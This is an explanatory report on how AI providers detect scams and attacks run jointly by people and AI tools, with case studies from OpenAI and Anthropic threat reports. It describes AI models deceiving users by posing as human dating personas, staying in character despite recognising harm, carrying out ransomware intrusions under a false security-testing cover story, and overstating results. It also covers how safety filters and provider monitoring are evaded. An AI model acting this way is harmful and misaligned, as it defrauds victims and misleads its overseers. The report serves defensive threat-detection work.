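# Detecting AI misuse by operations that combine human operators and automation

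## What a hybrid operation is and what an AI provider can see of it

A hybrid operation is an organised effort to abuse AI models, with the work split between people and software. People set the goals, handle problems and often talk to the victims. Scripts and AI agents (models with tools that let them run code or send messages as well as write text) do the high-volume work. Finding these operations falls largely to AI providers, the companies that offer access to a model through an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model).

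A scam office of ten people might run a fake dating service and hold twelve accounts with one provider. Ten are ordinary chat subscriptions, one for each worker, and two are API accounts. One API account powers a chatbot that greets anybody who clicks on the office's adverts. The other is used by a script that has the model write an opening message for each phone number on a list. When a target starts to answer warmly, a worker takes over and pastes every message into a chat window for translation and a suggested reply. The manager decides whom to press for money and how hard, and each evening asks the model to tidy up the day's figures.

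The office is invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that mixed typed ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot. OpenAI also found that workers in another scam operation used ChatGPT to record staff debts and fines. The people who direct or work in such a business are its operators. At first, the provider sees the office's operators only as twelve customers, ten who translate a great deal and two who look like small developers.

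### Bots, sock puppets and cyborgs

Research on social media supplies most of the vocabulary for this kind of abuse, but the terms fit imperfectly. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) defines a bot as an account that software controls mostly or entirely. That definition covers the office's chatbot but not the office's manager. A lone user is one person who pursues their own ends and has nobody to hand a conversation to. A sock puppet is a false identity that a person maintains, usually by hand. The office might run dozens of sock puppets on dating sites while its accounts with the AI provider carry the workers' real names.

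Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a term from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves it for sophisticated networks in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or to look authentic. The policy no longer requires that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate, a condition that would have excluded a dating scam. Meta's test is deception, so forty people typing by hand can meet it. An operation is hybrid if people and automation share the work, whether or not it deceives the AI provider about anybody's identity.

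A hybrid operation most closely resembles a cyborg account, which a person and a piece of software run together. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) quotes an early definition by Chu and colleagues, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", and points out that it leaves unclear whether the term covers someone who schedules posts through a tool such as Tweetdeck, or a broadcaster whose feed posts automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes cyborgs as accounts that alternate between human and software control.

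All of these definitions concern a single account, but an operation can be hybrid even if none of its accounts is a cyborg. In the invented office, ten of the twelve accounts are entirely human and two are entirely automated. A detector that classifies each account as human or automated could be right about all twelve and still miss the operation.

### Automation as a matter of degree

Researchers have not agreed on how much automation turns a person's account into a bot, and *Exploring social bots* (2024) calls setting such a threshold complex. *Social Bots* (2017) avoids the problem by defining bots to include partly human-steered action as well as full automation. An operation has no single level of automation to which a threshold could apply, because the level varies by task. The office's opening messages need no human attention once the script works, its conversations with a hesitant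 target are perhaps half automated, and the manager decides what sum to demand at the end.

The amount of human involvement also varies in honest work. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, compared how people produce blog posts and articles in two kinds of product. The median conversation in its chat and office-work apps took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Involvement also varies with the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls, the instructions a model issues to run code, look something up or send a message. People appeared to have some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest API tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones.

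### Why automation alone proves nothing

An account that posts all night without a pause is odd on a social network, but an API account that runs all night may belong to a legitimate customer, because the API is designed for programs and businesses pay for it to automate work. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses of its API as automation, compared with about half of the uses of its chat app. The automated share in the API data had fallen sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributed to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) reported that coding tasks kept moving from chat to more automated API workflows in the same period. If the method of classification can change the measured share that much, the share is a poor standard for judging whether an account is suspicious.

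The use of coding agents is even stronger evidence that automation alone does not indicate misuse. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. An average session had about 9 steps started by a person and about 74 triggered automatically by a tool's result. The most active 1% of sessions had more than 1,100 automatic steps. These research developers probably rely on agents more than most people do, but they were not misusing them. *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, from One Useful Thing, describes a project that kept the model Claude Fable working for nine and a half hours to build software for sorting messy research data. Heavy use is not a warning sign by itself either, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, by Anthropic's count.

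Runs of that length are still rare. In Anthropic's data, the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so a threshold set in October at the upper end of normal turn lengths would have flagged ordinary customers by January. Human typing does not prove that an account is innocent either, because in the invented office the ten hand-operated accounts take the victims' money.

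### What the provider can see

A provider can still see a good deal. The table shows the main kinds of evidence, what each might contain for the office, and why none is conclusive.

| Evidence | In the invented office | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Translated love letters, the chatbot's standing instructions, the manager's daily figures | Most of the text is innocent on its face. Under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing, there is nothing to reread |
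| Registration | Twelve names, email addresses and sign-up dates | Operators can invent names and generate addresses at random |
| Payment | The cards behind the subscriptions and the API bills | Cards may be virtual or stolen |
| Network address | One office connection, or the exit point of a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another address | Colleagues, students and VPN customers share addresses too |
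| Timing | Ten accounts that keep the same shifts, two that run around the clock | Honest offices keep shifts, and honest programs run at night |
| Tool calls | Requests to send a message or to update a victim's record | A request does not establish that anything happened outside the model |

Investigators combine these signals. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account had a randomly generated email address, was created shortly before it was used, and shared proxies with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. It turned out to belong to a reseller and to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

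How much a provider can see also depends on the product. Claude Code is Anthropic's own program, so the company can group its requests into sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. API requests arrive separately, and in February 2026 Anthropic said it had no reliable way to group them into sessions, so it studied each tool call in isolation. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

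Even the mix of human and automated work is hard for a provider to determine. A customer may have staff who check every output after it leaves the API, and the provider would see only an agent working alone. Claude, which did the classifying for the same study, sometimes made the opposite mistake and detected a human participant where there was none, for instance because the text it was processing had a human author. The chatbot in the invented office could easily cause the same mistake, because every message it handles comes from a real person, the victim.

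### What it usually cannot see

The victim is the largest gap in what the provider can see. The victim's messages may pass through the provider's systems, but they appear where any user's prompt would, with no sign that the writer believes a woman is replying. Anthropic encountered this in a network of more than 20 dating apps whose Claude-powered personas posed as people. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and the deception and the charges were, in Anthropic's words, "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the sampled conversations, the model's reasoning included recognition that a user was being harmed, but its replies stayed in character.

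A provider can also see what the office pays for its subscriptions, but not what victims pay the office. OpenAI inferred that the Cambodian romance scam might be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed, including workers' status reports to their bosses, which OpenAI could not verify.

An AI provider can see posts on other platforms only if it looks for them. It may have the text of an advert without knowing whether anyone published or read it. OpenAI's investigators traced some AI-written posts to social media, where a few had drawn tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch had drawn almost none. A provider therefore cannot estimate harm from the amount of text its model produced.

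Finally, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different points in their work. The invented office could write its adverts with one company's model, translate with another's and run its chatbot on a model installed on its own computers. Each provider would then see only part of the operation, and that part might include nothing more suspicious than translation.

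### Three layers of monitoring

Misuse monitoring at a provider works in three layers, which differ in how much activity they examine at once. Exchange classifiers are automated checks that evaluate a single request and response, or a single conversation. They are fast enough to run on large volumes of traffic and can block an answer before the customer receives it. They are good at catching requests that are dangerous in themselves, but most of the scam office's requests are ordinary ones, such as translating a love letter.

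Account-level analysis uses evidence from beyond any single exchange, called account-level signals: an account's history, registration, payment, connections and timing of use. It also includes linking, which means inferring that separate accounts belong to one operation. A payment card used for four subscriptions, or a victim's name that recurs in three workers' prompts, could be the first sign that the twelve customers are one office.

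Human investigation is the slowest layer, but it is the one in which people can ask what is actually going on. Analysts read what the automated systems have flagged, search public sources and exchange information with other companies. At Anthropic, a dedicated Threat Intelligence team does this work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the team as investigating real cases of misuse and helping to improve the company's defences. Automated safeguards and the team's investigations together identified a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

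A case from May 2026 shows why a provider may need to keep investigating after it blocks a request. A classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. The application named a military institute, which worried Anthropic's staff, so they investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of researchers from regions where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard in biology, where a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may ask the same question, and that signals about accounts and institutions are also necessary. The same argument applies to fraud, where individual requests are often even more innocuous.

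A detector's precision is the share of the accounts it flags that belong to abusive operations. Its recall is the share of accounts in abusive operations that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to abusive operations.

Suppose a detector flags nine of the office's twelve accounts. Its recall on that office is 75%. Its precision depends on how many honest translators and small developers it also flagged. When the base rate is low, even a small false positive rate can result in more honest users being flagged than scammers. Investigators can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged accounts. Recall is much harder to establish because nobody has a list of the operations the provider missed. The cases that providers publish are a poor substitute for such a list. Anthropic, for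 example, describes its published cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse.

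## How abuse on online platforms came to combine paid human labour with software

Email services and social networks dealt with operations that combined human labour and software long before AI models could write a convincing message. Researchers were able to study these operations unusually closely because much of the labour was for sale. They bought solved puzzles and fake accounts, gave made-up passwords to thieves, and in one study signed up as workers themselves.

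Operators combine people and software mainly to save money. A fake account or spam message earns very little, so operators automate as much as they can. Platforms respond with checks that programs tend to fail, such as a picture puzzle or a code sent to a phone. Paying a person to complete that one step has often been cheaper than writing better software for each new check, so operators automate only the rest.

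### Puzzle solvers paid by the thousand

A CAPTCHA is a test, usually a puzzle made of distorted text or pictures, that is supposed to be easy for a person and hard for a program. Websites put CAPTCHAs on their sign-up forms to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) follows one puzzle through the market for solving them. A program that was registering Gmail accounts reached a CAPTCHA and sent the image to a solving service, which charged $2 per thousand. The service passed it to a worker, who earned $1 per thousand. The worker spent a few seconds solving it, the service returned the answer, and the program finished opening the account.

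Motoyama and colleagues then submitted puzzles to eight such services for up to four months. The median answer took 14 seconds, and 86% to 89% of answers were correct at all but one of the services. The largest service could solve at least 27 to 41 puzzles a second, which implied that 400 to 500 people were available at the time. As recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, the amount workers could earn per thousand puzzles fell from $10 in 2007 to 50–75 cents by 2010.

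Paying these workers was cheaper than developing software to replace them. A program that the researchers tested on reCAPTCHA, a widely used version of the test, solved 18% to 30% of the puzzles. They estimated that a new solver with 30% accuracy and a development cost of $10,000 would have to attempt about 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand solved. A website could change its puzzle long before then. One popular spamming program solved the weak puzzles itself and sent the others to people.

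The researchers estimated the workers' location by sending puzzles that asked, in 14 languages, for the current time. Most workers retyped the question, but about 1,600 gave a readable time, and 78% of those times matched the time zone of China. Workload also followed a clear daily cycle at the two services that published it.

People are still paid to solve CAPTCHAs. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports a stable price of $1 to $4 per thousand, about what the cheaper services charged in 2010. *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*, by the security company F5, describes a trial as a paid solver that earned roughly $0.0004 per puzzle, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested seven solving services and found near-perfect results on most puzzles. The same services averaged only a 23% success rate against reCAPTCHA v3, and three of them failed every time. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor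 a score instead of a puzzle, which makes a worker's ability to read pictures much less useful.

AI models have now cast doubt on whether puzzles can separate people from programs at all. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that someone with no technical skill can get an ordinary AI assistant through reCAPTCHA v2's picture challenges by instructing it in plain language. Human solvers still compete on price, however. An earlier AI agent described in *Robot Visions* cost $24 per thousand challenges and solved 61% of them. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models could solve many types of puzzle for under 10 cents per success, but six hard types cost ten to a hundred times more. In *HLL* (2026), the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, still made mistakes when it had to click icons in order or rearrange a board. Stronger models have appeared since, so humans probably have less of an advantage than these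 figures suggest.

### Accounts and phone numbers for sale

Many operators buy accounts instead of registering them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account, and the merchants filled 70% of orders within a day. They had typically held the accounts for a month before selling them. Twitter at that time detected accounts mostly by their behaviour, such as posting spam links, so it eventually suspended only 8% of those that stayed unused.

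Merchants who sold Twitter accounts relied mostly on software. They registered accounts from computers in 164 countries, and most of the accounts that researchers bought had an internet address that no other purchased account shared. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the merchants' attempts failed, and they kept trying until enough succeeded. Two small sellers on the freelance site Fiverr had much higher success rates, 67% and 100%, which suggested that a person was solving the puzzles. A merchant with enough internet addresses could therefore do without much human labour.

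Each extra verification step raised the price of an account. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for accounts without one. Phone verification made a much bigger difference, with merchants advertising Facebook accounts for 10 cents each without it and 45 cents to $1.50 with it, although the researchers did not have permission to buy those accounts to test the offers.

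Phone verification has since become a large market of its own. A platform texts a code to the number given at sign-up, and a seller with thousands of SIM cards receives the code and passes it on for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index that tracks these fees on more than 500 platforms. Sellers can use a single SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. They recover the cost of the card from verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram and profit from the rest.

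The table converts the prices in these studies to the cost of passing a check a thousand times.

| Check | Price per 1,000 | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, solved by a person | $1–4 | 2026 | *ThermoCAPTCHA* |
| Email confirmation on a Twitter account | about $17 | 2012–13 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Phone code, Russia | $80 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone code, UK | $100 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
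| Phone code, US | $260 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone code, Australia | $3,240 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone code, Japan | $4,930 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone code for X or Instagram, world average | $100 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone code for TikTok or LinkedIn, world average | $110 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone code for Telegram, world average | $890 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |
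| Phone code for WhatsApp, world average | $1,020 | 2024–25 | University of Cambridge |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. They also found that cheap verifications may not work. When they tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the gap came from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

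The price of fake accounts also moves with demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, it rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that influence operations need local phone numbers on the two messaging apps because other users can see which country a number comes from. They inferred this from prices and did not observe the buyers.

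### Hijackers with a lunch break

Other operators steal accounts that already have a history and a list of friends. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014), in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, studied cases at Google between 2011 and 2014 in which people took over accounts by hand rather than with networks of infected computers. The hijackers got most of their passwords through phishing, which tricks people with fake messages and login pages. They sent the phishing emails in bulk, then decided for themselves which of the stolen passwords were worth using.

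Researchers entered 200 made-up Google logins into phishing pages. Hijackers tried to use 20% of them within half an hour and 50% within seven hours. Once inside a real account, a hijacker spent three minutes on average working out what it was worth, often by searching the mailbox for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". Hijackers abandoned accounts that looked unprofitable. They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on a promising one, and commonly wrote to the owner's contacts claiming to have been mugged abroad and to need a loan. They also targeted the contacts with phishing, and over the next 60 days hijacked the contacts' accounts 36 times as often as those of randomly chosen users.

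This kind of hijacking was difficult to detect because it was rare and looked normal. Google recorded about nine cases a day per million active users. The hijackers searched mailboxes, read messages and changed settings, as real owners do. They tried fewer than ten accounts a day on average from any one internet address.

Google reviewed the activity of five hijackers over a short period. They started work at around the same time each day, took the same one-hour lunch break and did little at weekends. They also followed a common timetable for processing new passwords and dividing their time between old and new victims. Their internet addresses and victims differed, but they used the same tools and shared some phone numbers. A check on a single login could not have revealed these patterns. Bursztein and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence of an organised group, and five people is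 a very small sample.

### Click farms

Click farms sell views, likes, followers and comments. Some employ people with phones, some run automated accounts, and many probably do both. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index reproduces prices from a 2022 study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence of how well social media companies resist manipulation. For €10, a buyer could get 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments.

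At those prices, the views must be almost entirely automated. If each view took a person five seconds, €10 would have to cover 125 hours of work, or 8 cents an hour, about a third of what F5's trial solver earned. Comments that took a minute each to write would bring in about €3 an hour before the seller's cut and the cost of the accounts, so an operator could afford to pay people in a low-wage country to write them. An AI model can now write comments too, so the price of a comment is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it.

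### Scam compounds

Human labour is most concentrated in the compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminal companies run long online frauds from guarded offices and dormitories. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger wins someone's trust over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

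The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% only made contact with targets and built trust. The other 13% were upper management, who extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technology. A worker would typically open with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile, then collect the target's name, age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team used the answers to decide whether to pursue the target. If they did, the worker followed a script for weeks or months of conversation and then handed the victim to a senior colleague.

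Scripts made this arrangement possible. "We just had to copy and paste," said one Malaysian survivor, who also described extensive training in how to manipulate victims emotionally. New workers needed no experience, and managers could hold everyone to strict quotas. Because the job was already split into standard steps with a handover at the end, a company could replace one step with software without changing the others.

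That replacement had begun by the time of the study. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer insiders described trials in which one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once. None reported an operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access to a model. The solving services had kept their human workers for the same reason. Senior staff still handled the final stage because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

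To test whether an AI could build trust, the researchers ran a week-long experiment. They told volunteers to expect WhatsApp chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was in fact an AI agent, built mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and designed to text like a person. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

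Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. They also rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be unlikely if they trusted both partners equally). Some briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea.

The result is striking, but the experiment had only 22 volunteers, and the difference in compliance comes down to about six of them. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may account for part of the gap. The human partners had neither a real scammer's months of practice nor the fear that drives many workers in the compounds. Installing a free app is also a far smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can hold a friendly conversation for a week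 without being found out, but much weaker evidence that AI agents outperform experienced scammers. The models were from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The same study tested three filters that developers use to screen messages, one each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues that covered only the friendly early stages, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter flagged 98% of a comparable set of tax scams, which contain threats and demands that the romance-baiting messages lacked.

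### What a higher price can and cannot do

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a cost, which stops an operator only if the abuse earns less than the price of getting past it. They gave rough figures for spam advertising medicines. Each message earned about $0.00001 and a solved CAPTCHA cost $0.001, so the spammer recovered the cost of a new email account after about 100 messages. If the email service shut the account down after 50 messages, the spammer would lose money. A CAPTCHA that spammers can get past is therefore still useful if a stronger check comes before the break-even point.

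By the same reasoning, however, no ordinary sign-up check is expensive enough to make romance-baiting unprofitable, although it may slow down the mass messaging at the start. According to Gressel and colleagues, operators often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a single profile, and victims frequently lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A phone code costs less than $5, even at Japanese prices. An AI provider that adds phone verification should expect it to deter cheap spam far more than scam offices.

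Google's phone checks show that raising the price of accounts can reduce abuse, at least for a while. Around 2010, Google began to demand a phone code for suspicious sign-ups, such as several from one internet address. Underground sellers had been asking about $8 for a thousand Gmail accounts. After the change, accounts became hard to find at any price, according to evidence that Motoyama and colleagues describe as anecdotal. By 2012 and 2013, merchants were advertising phone-verified Google accounts at $30 to $500 per thousand, so even the cheapest cost nearly four times the old price. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 of these accounts for *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* and found that sellers were making heavy use of free internet phone numbers. This cheap supply of numbers had ended the shortage.

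Twitter instead tried to destroy the merchants' stock. It used the patterns that Thomas, McCoy and colleagues had found to suspend an estimated 95% of the fraudulent accounts that the 27 merchants had registered. Of about 14,000 accounts that the researchers ordered immediately afterwards, 90% did not work when they were delivered. One merchant complained that every seller had lost their stock. Two weeks later, the share of accounts that did not work had fallen to 54%, and asking prices had not risen appreciably. Buyers paid more per working account briefly, until the merchants restocked. A single purge could have only a temporary effect while new accounts remained cheap to register.

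Google had more lasting success when it removed the benefit of a particular tactic. In 2011, hijackers who changed a victim's password also deleted the victim's emails in 46% of cases, apparently so that the victim could not warn friends about the scam. Google then let users restore deleted messages and contacts. A year later, the figure had fallen to 1.6%, but the study does not show that hijackers took over fewer accounts as a result.

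Laws can also raise prices, with similar limits. Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. They kept selling numbers from other countries, and some did so from inside Russia. The University of Cambridge researchers think that expensive SIM cards probably reduce malicious activity, but their index measures prices and stock, not how much abuse high prices prevent.

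If an operation can pay to pass every check, defenders have to rely more on the traces its work leaves. Human work leaves traces such as shared lunch breaks and daily cycles, which automation can remove. Merchants selling Twitter accounts registered them at random hours and from all over the world, so Thomas, McCoy and colleagues found no useful pattern in the timing of sign-ups. But the merchants' software built names from fixed templates, skipped steps that real users take after signing up and filled in forms at a characteristic speed. A detector based on these patterns recognised 95% of the accounts the researchers had bought, and almost everything it flagged was fraudulent. However, they ran it only on past registrations and warned that it would lose accuracy once merchants could adapt to it.

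## How people and AI models divide the work in documented operations

Operators once paid people to do what software could not, such as reading a distorted word or keeping up a friendly conversation. AI models can now do much of that work, so operators use people for other tasks. Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe several dozen operations, some in enough detail to show which tasks people did and which the models did.

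Most operators have added models to a business that already existed. In October 2025, OpenAI observed that the groups it caught were fitting AI into existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. The table sorts the main cases by the jobs operators left to people, and a large operation can belong in more than one row.

| What people did | What models did | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
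| Pressed the target for money or information | Greeted, flirted, translated, drafted replies | A romance scam in Cambodia, a recruitment effort aimed at Uyghurs in Syria |
| Showed that somebody real was there | Held most of the conversations, or did most of the job | A network of dating apps, North Korean remote workers |
| Chose targets and reviewed results | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data | Two state-linked espionage campaigns |
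| Ran the campaign on other platforms | Built software, polished articles, wrote reports for superiors | An election platform in Malaysia, a Russian front organisation in Latin America |

### Closing the deal

A Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI named Date Bait combined typed prompts with a chatbot. The scammers used a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer's access to target young men in Indonesia.

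Victims first saw a paid social media advert for Klub Romantis, supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. The scammers wrote the text with ChatGPT and aimed it at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who clicked reached an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent them to Telegram with a promo code and a tracking link.

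On Telegram, workers using ChatGPT shared the role of receptionist with automated software. The messages grew more romantic and explicit, and the receptionist invited the victim to join a dating platform called LoveCode or SexAction. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-written announcements congratulating invented customers on bonuses and prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, she passed him to a "mentor", a worker who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. In these messages, the mentor pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition or putting down a hotel deposit.

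The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill" and invented a fee to justify it. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error in the LoveCode system and promised a bonus in return. OpenAI's report gives this as $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time. When a victim had sent all he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked his case as closed.

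Gressel and colleagues found a similar handover in the compounds they studied, where junior workers built trust and senior staff then took the money. Date Bait automated more of the early stage, using a chatbot to deal with everyone who clicked on the advert. Workers could then spend their time on men who had already picked from the menu and followed the link to Telegram.

OpenAI could see so much of this because the scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". It also produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. A few workers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's description of how cases ended comes from messages that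 the scammers pasted into ChatGPT.

Operation False Witness, another scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, left less of this paperwork. Its workers posed as lawyers who could recover money for victims of earlier scams. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style, as a clerk at a real law firm might. Some accounts also generated fake bar association cards and attorney registration records, which revealed the fraud. Public warnings that the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued about the scam provided outside evidence.

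People can also close a deal for information. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking operator, possibly a contractor for state security, who was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and acted as an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the messages for slips. It then formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer.

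Because the operator needed Claude to translate every reply from the target, Anthropic could read both sides of a conversation on another company's platform. An operator who shared a language with the target would have had much less reason to paste the replies into Claude.

### Showing that somebody is real

The dating-app network that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 automated nearly all of its conversations. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps and power the personas on them, but advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. At 30 seconds per message, that would have taken about 175 people writing for eight hours every day.

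Claude could not appear on a live video call or follow someone back from a real social media account, and a suspicious user might well ask for either. The studio therefore recruited gig workers by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed, with about three AI personas for each real person. This ratio counts the profiles a user swiped through and does not measure what share of the messages came from people.

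Even the gig workers, who were real people, did not write many of their own messages. When a user wrote to one of them, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The tap cancelled any reply Claude was about to send, so Claude was apparently set up to answer for the workers as well. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and follow, and let them cash out once they had earned a small minimum. Operators who used CAPTCHA-solving services had likewise outsourced only the step that needed a person.

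Users had a quota that matching and messaging used up, and they paid for refills with in-app coins. If no real person was available, the apps generated fake likes and visitors or played a pre-recorded "video". The system also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

All of this happened in the apps, outside the exchanges that reached Claude. Each request instructed the persona never to disclose that it was automated, to avoid requests for photos and video calls, and to move the conversation through a fixed series of stages. A legitimate companion app might also tell its characters to stay in role, and the requests did not show what the user had been led to believe or what each message cost.

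Anthropic had developer documentation for the apps, which described features designed to deceive the app stores' reviewers. It does not explain how it obtained the documents, but the studio's use of Claude for programming is a likely source. If so, Anthropic learned more about the fraud from the few accounts that built the apps than from millions of messages from the accounts that ran them. The provider of the small model would have found the fraud even harder to detect, since it handled little more than short reply suggestions, photo scores and moderation checks. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies involved.

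Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who took remote jobs at technology companies to raise money for the country's weapons programmes. The operatives held the jobs and collected the salaries, but they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks, or even communicate professionally, without Claude.

In that case, 61% of the activity Anthropic examined was building website interfaces and 26% was other programming, both ordinary work for a junior developer. The deception was about who was doing the work and for whom, which the code did not reveal. Anthropic started from accounts that public reporting had already exposed and found more by exchanging intelligence privately.

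### Supervising agents

Software can do more on its own in network intrusions, because the target is usually another machine. The same 2025 report from Anthropic describes one criminal who used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then broke into networks, chose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

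In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in or to decide what data to take.

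Several security specialists were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont objected that the report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders search for the same intruders. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the group used. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get more cooperation from the models than anyone else seemed to get. Anthropic reported that Claude had overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. A person had to check those claims, so the few minutes of human attention mattered more than one would guess from the percentage.

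The percentage also depends on what one counts. An agent issues many small commands for every decision a person makes, so it will always account for most of the actions. In the everyday coding sessions that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded, about 89% of the steps were automatic. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that 80% to 90% is normal when people give work to a coding agent. It is weak evidence of whether the group could have managed without its human members.

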